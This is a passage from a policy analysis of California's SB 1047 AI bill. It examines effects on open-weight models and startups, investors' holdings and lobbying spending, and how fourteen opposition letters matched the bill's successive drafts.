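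Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open software and models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August. They praised CalCompute and said they supported regulation, but compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Anthropic had answered a similar comparison, to a laptop, by pointing out that developers can train a model to refuse. That answer is much weaker for open weights, because a user can train the refusals out.

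The three organisations also objected to having to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives. A week later, the August amendments replaced this with a requirement for a testing procedure that evaluated the risk with reasonable care, which met much of the complaint. More broadly, the organisations asked lawmakers to divide responsibility according to what each party could do to prevent harm, but the enrolled text did not do this. The user who stripped a model's safeguards for $10,000 had no duties under the bill, although criminal and tort law would still have applied. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), published the same month as the amendments, Mozilla still expected the bill to harm the open-source community and concentrate AI in fewer companies.

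Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes another critic, Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, as saying that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". He was right that the bill set no time limit on a developer's liability for a released copy. But the central duties applied before release, so a court hearing a case years later would mainly have asked whether the developer had been careful when it published the weights.

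Some supporters thought the bill was meant to deter certain releases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, said of the developers of such releases that if SB 1047 stopped them, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". This argument is persuasive for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but less so for one whose main danger is an expensive cyberattack, because the same model might help many more companies find and fix their own weaknesses. Understanding AI compared the problem to trucks, which are occasionally used as bombs but are too useful to ban. Courts weigh benefits when they decide whether a risk is reasonable, but nobody could be sure how they would do so here. Understanding AI expected Meta's lawyers to play it safe and recommend not publishing.

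### What startups stood to lose

Even a startup with no duties under SB 1047 could have lost money if it had built its product on an open-weight model and the bill led developers to stop giving models away. CalMatters reported that startups widely use open models to keep costs down, and opponents told Bloomberg Law that small companies might be left with nothing if Meta closed its models.

A developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. This lack of control exposes the developer to liability, but it also protects startups, which could have kept using their own copies even if the attorney general had the model shut down. Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups might suddenly lose access to a model after a shutdown, which could happen to customers of a closed model. Developers could also have kept publishing models below the bill's thresholds without any duties. Llama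 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38 percent of the bill's compute threshold.

Users would therefore have lost access to the most powerful future open models. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill banned no existing open-source model but predicted a gradual phase-out. Understanding AI wrote that the market might split into powerful closed models and much weaker open ones. Even then, a developer could probably have used a covered model's outputs to train a smaller model from scratch and published that, since a separately trained model is not a copy.

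Small losses spread over many startups can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 startups would each save $1 million a year by using a free covered model instead of a closed one. Without the bill, there is a 50 percent chance that someone would publish such a model, and the bill would stop one in five of those releases. The expected cost to each startup is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1,000,000, or $100,000 a year, and the total is $50 million a year. That is more than three times the highest estimate of what a covered developer would have spent on compliance in its first year. The indirect cost could exceed the direct one, but this estimate depends on several guesses about what other companies would do.

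It also depends on whether startups could find a substitute. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told CalMatters that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese models were already close. Three of the six best open models under Stoica's own ranking method were Chinese, and *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from the research company Answer.AI, rated two Chinese models above Llama 3 in June. Chinese developers later took the lead in open-weight models even though Newsom vetoed the bill. A startup willing to use their models would have lost much less if Meta had stopped publishing its own, though some customers, such as government contractors, may not accept a Chinese model.

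### How many builders were exposed

When the legislature passed SB 1047, no developer had published an open-weight model that the bill would have covered. As far as outsiders could tell, that was still true in mid-2025. Epoch AI then estimated that two models had used more than 10^26 training operations, and neither had public weights. Meta's largest model was well below the threshold.

It is unclear whether any open-weight release has passed both thresholds since then. A model's size is a poor guide to its training compute, because many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the compute threshold.

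Only companies with covered models could have faced the bill's liability for open-weight copies, so smaller companies that publish open models would not have faced it. If five to ten companies have trained a covered model by now, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their largest models closed, then at most about seven companies, and possibly none, could have been liable.

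## Investors' records: startup holdings and lobbying spending

A venture capital firm that trained no models would have had no duties under SB 1047. Yet *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against the bill, describes the firm as the loudest voice in the fight. Any losses to such a firm would have come through the companies whose shares it owned.

### What investors held in August 2024

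Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told Wiener that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms. Committed capital is the money a fund's backers have promised to supply over the fund's life, so the $35 billion includes money the firm had yet to invest and money it had put into companies with little connection to AI. Lovely gives the firm's size as $43 billion, perhaps because that figure includes gains on past investments, but neither total measures the firm's AI investments.

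Most of the money in a venture fund belongs to its backers. The National Venture Capital Association listed pension funds, endowments and foundations among them in a September letter asking Newsom for a veto (NVCA, 2024). In *Andreessen Horowitz is adding major California pension funds to its LP base*, Mathews (2023) found from public records that a16z had raised $400 million from CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. CalPERS, a California public body, would therefore have borne part of any loss on the a16z fund it backed.

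Y Combinator invests in many very young companies. About half of its startups were AI-related, according to the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Over 140 companies, including healthcare and finance firms, signed the accelerator's letter against the bill, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Such firms usually build on another company's model.

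The opponents also included rich individuals. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the supporters' side, named the investors Ron Conway and Reid Hoffman, as well as Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan.

OpenAI is the first of three companies in a16z's portfolio that could plausibly have become covered developers. In early 2023 a16z, Sequoia Capital and two other firms bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of around $29 billion, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI valued at $80B after deal*. A sale a year later valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), so shares from the 2023 deal had roughly tripled in value. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* instead dates a16z's purchase to 2021 and puts the gain at 4.3 times. The firm may have bought in both years.

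Sacra also estimates that investors who came in when OpenAI was worth $1 billion, including Hoffman and Khosla Ventures, had made 86 times their money on paper. On that basis, Khosla's $50 million had become $4.3 billion. The estimate divides $86 billion by $1 billion and doesn't account for shares OpenAI issued later. Those would have reduced the early investors' percentage stakes, so the true gains were probably smaller.

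Fortune (2024) reported that xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 from a group that included a16z and Sequoia. The deal valued xAI at $24 billion, up from $18 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6B at $24B valuation to build new AI* (2024). The group therefore bought about a quarter of the company.

The third company is France's Mistral. a16z led its €385 million round in December 2023, which valued it at €2 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023). In June 2024, a16z invested again in a €595 million round that valued Mistral at €5.8 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €595 Million Series* (2024). With the new money subtracted from that valuation, the December shares had gained about 160 percent in six months.

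| Company | Opponents of the bill who had invested | Last valuation before August 2024 | Largest model by mid-2025, as a share of the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | a16z, Reid Hoffman | $86 billion | 64% |
| xAI | a16z | $24 billion | 460% |
| Mistral | a16z | €5.8 billion | 21% |

The announcements do not include a16z's percentage stake in any of these companies. None of the three had a known covered model in August 2024, so an investor's concern about penalties would have been about the next generation of models. The firm invested more in Mistral in September 2025, at a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €1.7 Billion Series* (2025), but that was a year after the veto and has no bearing on what the firm stood to lose from SB 1047.

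### How the bill could have lowered a fund's returns

The most direct route was a loss at a covered developer, which its shareholders would have borne in proportion to their holdings.

Developers might have passed their compliance costs on to startups that build on their large models, but the price increase would probably have been tiny. For example, a developer with $1.5 billion in yearly revenue could recover $15 million in compliance costs, about the top of the range estimated earlier, by raising its prices 1 percent. A startup that pays the developer $2 million a year would then pay $20,000 more. Losing access to a model could cost the startup far more.

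A fund usually makes its money when a portfolio company goes public or a larger company buys it. A buyer of a covered developer would also have taken on the risk of a lawsuit over models the developer had already released, so it would have offered less for the company. That concern hardly applies to a startup that never trained a covered model, and the startup's likely buyers, such as Google, would have had to comply with the bill anyway.

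A startup that loses money every month can run out of cash while nervous investors wait to see how a law works. Venture firms also have to raise money, and they commonly charge their backers about 2 percent of committed capital a year. At that rate, if worries about regulation made a firm's next fund $1 billion smaller, the firm would collect $20 million less in fees each year, even if every company it had already invested in did well.

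### A penalty compared with a fall in valuations

Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of a developer worth $24 billion, along with $5 billion of shares in other AI startups. If a court ordered the developer to pay $100 million, the maximum for a first violation involving a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the fund's share of the penalty would be $1 million. If the bill instead lowered the value of the other startups by 1 percent, the fund would lose $50 million.

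| Event | Loss to the fund |
|---|---|
| Developer pays a $100 million penalty | $1 million |
| Developer pays $5 billion in damages | $50 million |
| Developer fails and its shares become worthless | $240 million |
| Other AI startups lose 1 percent of their value | $50 million |
| Other AI startups lose 5 percent of their value | $250 million |

A 5 percent fall in value across the startups would cost this fund slightly more than the developer's complete failure. A fund like this could therefore reasonably care more about market sentiment than about the penalty clause, even though none of its other startups would have owed the state anything.

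The penalty in the table follows from the text of the bill, but the 1 percent fall is an invented number. It could just as well be 0.01 percent, and the fund would then lose only $500,000. Some startups' valuations might even have risen, because the bill would have placed duties on their largest competitors but not on them, and CalCompute might have given some of them access to cheaper computing.

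The firm managing the fund would bear only part of these losses. Managers commonly keep 20 percent of a fund's profits, so in a profitable fund, a $50 million fall would cost them $10 million and the backers $40 million.

Limited liability caps what the fund can lose from the developer. A company is legally separate from its shareholders, who can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the company's debts. If the developer in the example had $24 billion in assets and owed victims $30 billion, the fund would lose its $240 million stake but would not owe any of the remaining $6 billion. Venture funds are usually partnerships that protect their own backers in a similar way, so CalPERS would not have had to pay a judgment against a company in a16z's portfolio. The bill's clause on affiliated companies would rarely have changed this for a minority investor.

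Because of this ceiling, the developer's shareholders have about the same financial interest in preventing a $100 billion disaster as a $24 billion one.

### Whether holdings predicted positions

The best-known cases only partly fit the idea that investors opposed the bill because of the shares they owned. If that were the reason, those with the most to lose should have opposed it most.

| Person or company | Financial interest | Position |
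|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Nearly 100 AI firms, including OpenAI, xAI and Mistral | Opposed |
| Y Combinator | Many young startups, about half of them AI-related | Opposed |
| Reid Hoffman | Early investment in OpenAI | Opposed |
| Ron Conway | Some AI investments | Opposed |
| Elon Musk | Owner of xAI | Supported |
| Imbue | An AI startup that would have had duties, according to Wiener | Supported |

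Musk is the clearest exception. Fortune (2024) reported his support in late August, shortly before the bill's final votes. Six months later, xAI released the model that would probably have been the first on the market to fall under the bill. Musk and a16z both owned shares in xAI but took opposite sides, so a stake in a future covered developer cannot have been enough to decide an investor's position.

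Musk may have thought the bill was right, since he had worried about AI safety for years. He might also have expected it to burden OpenAI and Google as much as xAI, leaving him at no disadvantage. Some opponents also saw a competitive motive, arguing that the largest AI companies wanted the bill because it would burden smaller rivals. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with that theory.

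In April 2024, Wiener told a Senate committee that Imbue "would be subject to this legislation" and had sent an unqualified letter of support (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, 2024). At that stage the bill also covered models with capabilities similar to one trained with 10^26 operations. The enrolled text dropped that test, so it might not have covered Imbue. Still, Imbue supported an early draft when it expected to bear the cost of complying, before amendments reduced that cost.

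Other investors had holdings similar to a16z's. Sequoia, for example, had invested in both OpenAI and xAI. But by Lovely's account, nobody else campaigned nearly as hard as a16z, which suggests that these stakes alone did not determine how hard an investor campaigned.

Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* presents Conway as a major Democratic donor with a financial interest in the bill's defeat. Astral Codex Ten blamed his influence for the veto but admitted that it could not fully explain why he cared, because he had no more AI investments than many other people. The blog had an incentive to attribute his opposition to money, so its doubt deserves some weight.

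Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, argued in an op-ed that the bill's shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI. Lovely notes that she did not disclose a16z's investment in her $1 billion startup. The omission deprived readers of relevant information, but it does not prove that the investment changed what she wrote. Many academics without startups had similar fears about open models.

Supporters had financial interests too. According to Astral Codex Ten, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics of the bill called it a conflict of interest. He kept supporting the bill afterwards, which is better evidence of his motives than disclosure would have been. None of the investors on the other side gave up their holdings and kept opposing the bill.

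On the evidence here, holdings explain why investors paid attention to SB 1047 better than they explain which side they took. Investors with many startups might be expected to oppose the bill more than people with one large company, because a broad portfolio is more exposed to a general fall in valuations. That pattern fits a16z, Y Combinator, Musk and Imbue, but not OpenAI, which opposed the bill with only its own business to protect. The sample is also badly skewed because it includes only people who took a public position. By 2024 most large technology investors owned shares in AI companies, so a fair test would include all of them, even those who kept quiet.

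### The investors' own reasons

Martin Casado, the a16z partner who argued most forcefully against the bill, said after the veto, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias" (Brice 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). He thought investors should have a voice in the debate but should not lead it, though he had led it himself.

Casado called SB 1047 the worst of hundreds of American AI bills because it made developers liable. He said that making them liable might be worth doing for AI but would break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. In an interview published by a16z, his colleague Anjney Midha predicted that other states would copy a California law.

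Together, these arguments imply a larger stake than the bill's own penalties. If ten other states had passed liability laws, some with thresholds of $10 million instead of $100 million, many more of a16z's companies would have had legal duties as developers and lawyers to pay. A firm with nearly 100 AI investments could rationally spend heavily to prevent that, even if SB 1047 itself would have cost it very little. But this loss depends on what other legislatures would have done, and nothing in SB 1047 obliged them to follow California.

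The venture association focused more on the risk that startups would leave California. NVCA (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August that over 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020. It argued that compliance burdens are hardest on small teams and would encourage developers to move to other states or countries. California had a budget deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes, so "even a slight migration" could reduce its revenue.

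The association's figures weaken its case, because they average about $38 million per startup, for all purposes, over more than four years. A company with that much money could not have spent $100 million on computing for one model, so it would have had no duties to escape by moving. A few startups had far more than the average, but they were not small teams. Parts of the letter were also out of date. It quoted a requirement to exclude any "hazardous capability" and a penalty based on development costs excluding labour, but neither was still in the bill by July.

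The value of leaving California for a covered developer depended on whether SB 1047 would apply to developers outside the state. Wiener had maintained that it would, in which case a move to Texas would have saved nothing unless the developer also gave up its Californian customers. Andreessen Horowitz replied that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer could avoid the bill by leaving. If so, moving would have saved perhaps $4 million to $15 million in first-year compliance costs. The developer would have had to persuade its researchers to move, and some would probably have joined a competitor instead.

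a16z cited new offices or headquarters that Apple, HP and Tesla set up in North Carolina and Texas as evidence that companies leave California. It also noted that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. The companies' moves had nothing to do with AI law, but they show that large companies will relocate when the total cost of staying is high enough.

The argument that startups would leave also concerns California's finances more than the investors'. The state would have lost tax revenue and jobs. A fund would have kept its shares in a startup that moved to Austin, and would have lost money only if the move made the company less successful. a16z had already invested outside the state, in a company in Paris.

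### What the market did

The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that if the bill passed, uncertainty about liability would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries to close or leave the state. The analysis was a forecast and did not measure how investors had reacted. CalChamber, which was campaigning against the bill, released it six days after the Appropriations Committee approved the August amendments, so Encina would have had little time to take them into account.

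Economists usually measure a market's reaction with an event study, which compares a company's share price with the rest of the market in the days around a piece of news. This method is poorly suited to SB 1047 because most of the affected companies were private and had no daily share price. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was publicly traded, but it was worth roughly $2 trillion, so even a $300 million penalty would have been 0.015 percent of its value, far less than the 1.5 percent or so that share prices often move on an ordinary day.

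Funding rounds are a cruder measure of how much investors feared the bill. The venture association counted $31 billion raised by Californian AI startups in 2024 by early August. Subtracting this from its total leaves $128 billion for 2020 to 2023, or $32 billion a year. Investors had therefore put in almost an average year's money in about seven months, and the bill was before the legislature for nearly six of them. Funding might have grown even faster without the bill, but any fear investors had of SB 1047 was small compared with their enthusiasm for AI.

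Sequoia and a16z went ahead with a large investment in xAI even though the company was likely to become a covered developer if the bill became law. xAI announced the deal on 26 May, five days after the Senate passed the bill. The investors had probably agreed the price earlier, and they may have expected the Assembly or Newsom to stop the bill.

### Lobbying outlays

Companies that lobby California's state government disclose their spending every quarter. The reports list the bills a company lobbied on but do not break down spending by bill, so they do not show how much any company spent on SB 1047.

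Google reported more than $10.7 million in lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). Of that, $9.75 million went to two associations that advertised against bills to make technology companies pay for journalism, which left roughly $950,000 for everything else. Google's report lists more than 30 bills, according to LAist, and SB 1047 was one of the company's priorities. An equal split would put about $30,000 on each bill. Google may well have spent several times that on SB 1047, but that would still be a small part of the $10.7 million.

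CalMatters reported that Amazon spent more than $918,000 on lobbying in the same quarter and Meta nearly $366,000, again on many subjects. Amazon's report for October to December 2024 lists SB 1047 alongside at least five other bills, according to the California Target Book, which indexes the filings. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 by then, so a bill's appearance in a report does not establish that the company was lobbying much on it at the time.

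OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024, according to KQED. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's. The firm's state lobbying records also cover matters unrelated to AI. Mathews found from them that the firm was seeking money from CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers.

Axios (2024) gives third-quarter lobbying totals of $450,000 for a16z, $430,000 for OpenAI and $220,000 for Anthropic. These totals cover federal lobbying, so they should not be counted as spending on SB 1047, a California bill. Federal spending by a16z fell from $660,000 the quarter before, even though its campaign against SB 1047 was most intense in the third quarter.

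Even a perfect record of spending on SB 1047 would be a poor measure of how much money a company had at stake. A company should spend on lobbying only as long as the money changes the odds enough to justify the expense. A lobbyist who can raise the chance of a veto by 1 percentage point is worth up to $500,000 to a firm that would lose $50 million under a bill. A lobbyist who can raise it by 10 points is worth the same amount to a firm that would lose $5 million. A company can also let a trade association lobby for it and spend nothing itself. Much of the campaign consisted of letters, interviews and posts by partners already on the payroll.

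The sums have since grown. Technology companies spent $39 million on Californian politics in 2025, as much as the oil and gas industry, according to Route Fifty (2026). In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that a16z's two founders had given $25 million to a political committee that supports the AI industry. This money was a response to a growing number of state AI laws, and it fits Midha's claim that investors worried about precedent. It can't be used to estimate what was at stake in SB 1047, because the bill had been dead for more than a year.

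## Letters of opposition: which provisions drew objections

Companies, investors and trade groups sent letters opposing SB 1047 from the spring of 2024 until Newsom vetoed it. Most of the letters are dated, so we can compare their objections with the draft available at the time. Some objections were to costly provisions in that draft, some to symbolic provisions, and some to provisions that legislators had already removed or never included. Others did not address any provision.

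### Fourteen letters and the drafts they addressed

Engine (2024), a non-profit that lobbies for startups, wrote to Wiener on 6 August. OpenAI (2024) followed on 21 August, after the Appropriations Committee had approved many amendments. Before the bill reached Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and a coalition that included the trade association NetChoice (2024) asked him to veto it. The California Chamber of Commerce sent legislators its *Floor Alert* (2024) a few days before the Assembly voted. The software association SIIA wrote its *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) with the Consumer Technology Association and sent it the day after the final vote.

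The table matches each letter to the version of the bill current at the time, using the dates in LegiScan's list of versions. For the letters from Y Combinator, Meta and Google, it uses the passages that journalists and Wiener quoted.

| Letter | Draft in force | Costly provisions in that draft | Provisions removed or never included | Symbolic provision, or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber, SIIA and eight others, 8 May | 30 April | Perjury, penalties, punitive damages, deletion of models, shutdown, customer checks, incident reports | None evident | Federal rules, relocation, cost to the state |
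| Y Combinator, June | June drafts | Liability for misuse, perjury, thresholds, shutdown | Prison for failing to foresee misuse | Relocation, tax revenue |
| Meta, June | June drafts | Safety tests, duties for open-weight models | None quoted | Innovation in California |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | 3 July | Thresholds, perjury, protocol, audit, penalties, court orders, shutdown | Duties for anyone who modifies a model | Open-source committee, constitutional limits, relocation |
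| NVCA, 6 August | 3 July | Perjury, penalties, shutdown | "Hazardous capability" test, penalty based on development costs | Federal rules, relocation, tax revenue |
| Engine, 6 August | 3 July | Thresholds, liability, effect on open models | Safety determination before training | National standards, relocation |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 8 August | 3 July | "Reasonable assurance", tests for derivatives, power to change the compute threshold | None | Definition of open source |
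| Google, by mid-August | 3 July or earlier | None quoted | None quoted | California as a place to do business |
| OpenAI, 21 August | 19 August | State enforcement as a whole | None | Federal rules, relocation, national security |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | 19 August | "Developer requirements", unspecified | None | Federal rules, small business |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 23 August | 22 August | Liability for derivatives, customer checks, shutdown, "reasonable care" | Automatic liability for any harm | Federal rules, foreign competition |
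| NetChoice and seven others, late August | 19 or 22 August | "Reasonable care", thresholds, compliance costs | None | CalCompute, theoretical harms |
| SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association, 30 August | Final text | Liability without agreed safety standards | Duty to foresee every misuse | Federal rules, relocation |
| NVCA, 12 September | Final text | None named | None | Federal rules, relocation |

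Ten of the fourteen letters objected to at least one identifiable costly provision in the draft current at the time. The exceptions are the letters from OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the venture association's September letter, and the one sentence from Google quoted by CalMatters, which warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Eight letters called for national rather than state rules, and eight predicted that companies or investment would leave.

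The letters to Newsom are mostly vaguer than those to legislators. A governor can sign or veto a bill but can't amend it, so there was little point in telling him which clause to fix. A vague letter sent to him in September is therefore weak evidence that its writer had no particular clause in mind.

Only the May coalition, Andreessen Horowitz and the venture association's August letter gave the penalty percentages. Only the coalition named damages, which could have cost a developer more than anything else in the bill, and it noted that the April amendments expressly allowed punitive damages. Other opponents wrote about "liability", which would include damages, but didn't indicate how much it might be. No opponent except Y Combinator, Meta and Google mentioned the uniform price list, the ban on shifting liability to customers or the clause on affiliated companies.

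The whistleblower rules also drew little comment. CalMatters noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them in lengthy letters, but SIIA and its allies complained in May that a developer might have to send an employee monthly updates about a concern it had already dealt with. The penalties for breaking these rules were small, but an employee who reported a violation could have exposed the developer to the bill's larger penalties. Companies therefore had some financial reason to dislike the rules, though saying so in public would have looked bad.

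Few objections concerned symbolic provisions. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face asked for a broader definition of an open-source model, but in the July draft the term mattered mainly for an advisory committee. NetChoice and its co-signers complained that the legislature had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study, although the change took away nothing they already had.

NetChoice's coalition also called the harms that the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". If so, developers had almost no reason to fear paying damages for a catastrophe, but they would still have had to pay for compliance. The coalition raised compliance costs too, citing the bill's use of "average market prices" for cloud computing, which it thought nobody could determine because large customers negotiate their own prices. Prices do vary a lot, but the bill let the developer make a reasonable assessment, so the coalition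 was wrong that the provision left developers "subject to regulatory whim".

The R Street Institute, which signed NetChoice's letter, had earlier made a better argument about the cost threshold. It argued that a company whose training run exceeded the threshold would have continuing duties, while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later, at lower prices, might have none. This would have disadvantaged whoever trained first, but only for models that cost close to $100 million to train.

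### The Andreessen Horowitz letter, heading by heading

Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page letter to Wiener is the most detailed of the August letters. It has seven headings and is signed by the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

| Subject of the heading | Target in the July draft | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Startups and thresholds | Compute and cost tests, fine-tuning rule | Costly |
| Perjury | Certifications of compliance | Costly |
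| New civil liability | Protocol, security, audit, penalties, court orders | Costly |
| California's economy | None | No provision |
| Vagueness | "Reasonable assurance", definition of AI | Costly, except for the definition |
| Kill switch | Full shutdown | Costly |
| Open source | Advisory committee | Mostly symbolic |

Four of the firm's headings dealt with provisions that could have cost a covered developer money, and therefore its investors too. A fifth did so in part. This count does not depend on whether the firm described the provisions correctly.

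On thresholds, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". This was probably the most alarming sentence in the letter for a small company, but it was wrong, because the draft on LegiScan did not count people as developers if they stayed below the fine-tuning threshold.

Under civil liability, the firm listed the security measures, protocol, annual review and outside audit, then the penalties of 10 and 30 percent and the possible orders to shut down or delete a model. It warned that startups might lose access to a model "if the AG orders the developer to shut down". The attorney general would have had to ask a court for such an order. The firm did not mention that, under the July draft, the court could grant one only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

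The firm also worried that competitors could obtain the confidential information developers gave the state through a public records request. A developer might well lose more from a leaked test report than from a fine, because the report could show rivals how the developer had built its model. The final text let developers redact the protocols and audit reports they published, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

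The complaint about vagueness was strongest on "reasonable assurance", which the draft defined only as not meaning full or practical certainty. A developer could not tell from this how much testing was enough. The firm's complaint about the definition of AI was weaker. The firm thought undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments" might bring in ordinary software, and Y Combinator had raised a similar fear about Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered that the thresholds excluded such programs. Even a very broad definition of AI would not have affected a company whose software took far less than 10^26 operations to train.

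The last heading dealt with a committee that would advise the state on open-source AI. Andreessen Horowitz feared that courts would treat the committee's guidelines as a standard of conduct, and that developers who ignored them could be sued. Courts do sometimes use non-binding guidelines this way. But the July draft required the committee to write guidelines for open-source models that could not cause a critical harm, and developers of such models had little reason to expect a lawsuit under this bill.

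The firm cited the subdivision that contained the penalties but did not mention the damages and punitive damages in the same subdivision. It also did not mention the next subdivision, which voided contracts that shifted liability to customers and let courts hold affiliated companies liable. An investor that feared for its own assets might have been expected to object to that subdivision first.

One explanation is that the firm's lawyers saw little to fear in those clauses. The ban on shifting liability would have protected startups in the firm's portfolio, and the clause on affiliated companies was very unlikely to reach a minority investor. This fits the idea that the firm objected to what could cost it money, but it does not explain why the firm didn't mention damages, which could have ruined a company such as xAI. The firm may have thought that "liability" covered damages, or preferred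 not to discuss them while its companies were raising money.

### OpenAI and the case for federal regulation

OpenAI had a more direct stake than any venture firm, since it was likely to train a covered model within a few years. In the company's letter, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate the largest models because they affect national security and competition with China. He did not mention any penalty, damages award, audit or court order.

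OpenAI's reasoning began with the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the bill's definition of critical harm. Federal agencies know more about these weapons than California's do, and few people have the skills to assess whether an AI model could help build one. If states hired some of those people, OpenAI argued, the federal government would have fewer and the country would be less prepared. The company accepted that states could regulate deepfakes and biased hiring software.

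Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also said the company had acknowledged that the bill could be implemented. This second claim goes too far, because OpenAI had expressed support only for the intent behind some provisions.

The first claim is nearly right, but it does not answer the objection. OpenAI did name the safety protocols, enforcement by the attorney general and the new Board of Frontier Models, and it objected to putting state bodies in charge of them. Someone who thinks California should not enforce such a law has no reason to suggest a better penalty clause. If legislators had accepted the argument, they would have removed every penalty, damages claim and court order from the bill.

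OpenAI's letter is weak evidence of its financial stake, because the company could have sent the same letter whether the bill cost developers $10,000 or $10 billion. The federal bills it endorsed would have supported the U.S. AI Safety Institute, computing for researchers and AI education. As the letter describes them, none would have fined a developer. A company that wanted to avoid liability could therefore have argued for federal regulation, but so could one that sincerely thought Washington would regulate AI better.

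Other opponents tied the federal argument more closely to cost. Engine wrote that startups find one national standard easier to follow than several. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the bill would duplicate federal work. SIIA argued that the science of measuring AI risk was too young to support legal liability and that the federal institute should develop standards first.

Complying with different state laws can be expensive. If ten states each required a separate annual outside audit at $0.5 million to $2 million, the range assumed earlier for one audit, a developer would spend $5 million to $20 million a year. SB 1047 would have accounted for only a tenth of that, and other states might have accepted California's audit. Businesses object to the combined cost of a patchwork of laws, and it is hard to say how much of that cost to attribute to the first law.

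The main reply to calls for federal legislation was that Congress might never act. In a letter to Representative Lofgren, Wiener (2024) wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". He added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed other California AI bills, which makes their preference for a different kind of law less convincing.

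Many of the letters also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the federal government, as a reason California did not need to act. Wiener warned that the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order, CalMatters reported in August. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than six months after most of the opponents wrote. The revocation weakened their argument, though it does not prove that a state law was the right answer.

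### Leaving California

Y Combinator told Wiener that companies outside the state "will be free from this burden as written", which would create "a massive incentive" to move. Wiener answered that the bill, like the state's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered.

Andreessen Horowitz thought developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, because its definition of a developer mentioned no place. Wiener may have been right that courts would read the bill differently, but the legislature did not add the one sentence that could have settled the question.

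The firm also argued that SB 1047 violated the U.S. Constitution by burdening commerce between states far more than it benefited California. A lawyer can plead the two arguments in the alternative, but they can't both describe what a company would face. If a developer could avoid the bill by moving to Nevada, the burden on the rest of the country would be fairly small. If the bill applied in Nevada too, the burden would be larger, but moving there would not help.

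Lofgren's version had a similar problem. In the passage OpenAI quoted, she warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere helps only if the bill doesn't reach companies outside the state, while withholding a model from Californians makes sense mainly if the bill does reach them. Her evidence, according to the House Science Committee Democrats, was Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe, so it supports only the second prediction.

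None of the opponents who predicted departures compared the cost of moving with the cost of complying, but several wrote about the loss to California. In *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, Y Combinator warned that "even a marginal shift" of startups could hurt the state's budget, a sensible argument to make to legislators with a deficit to close. The venture association echoed the warning in August.

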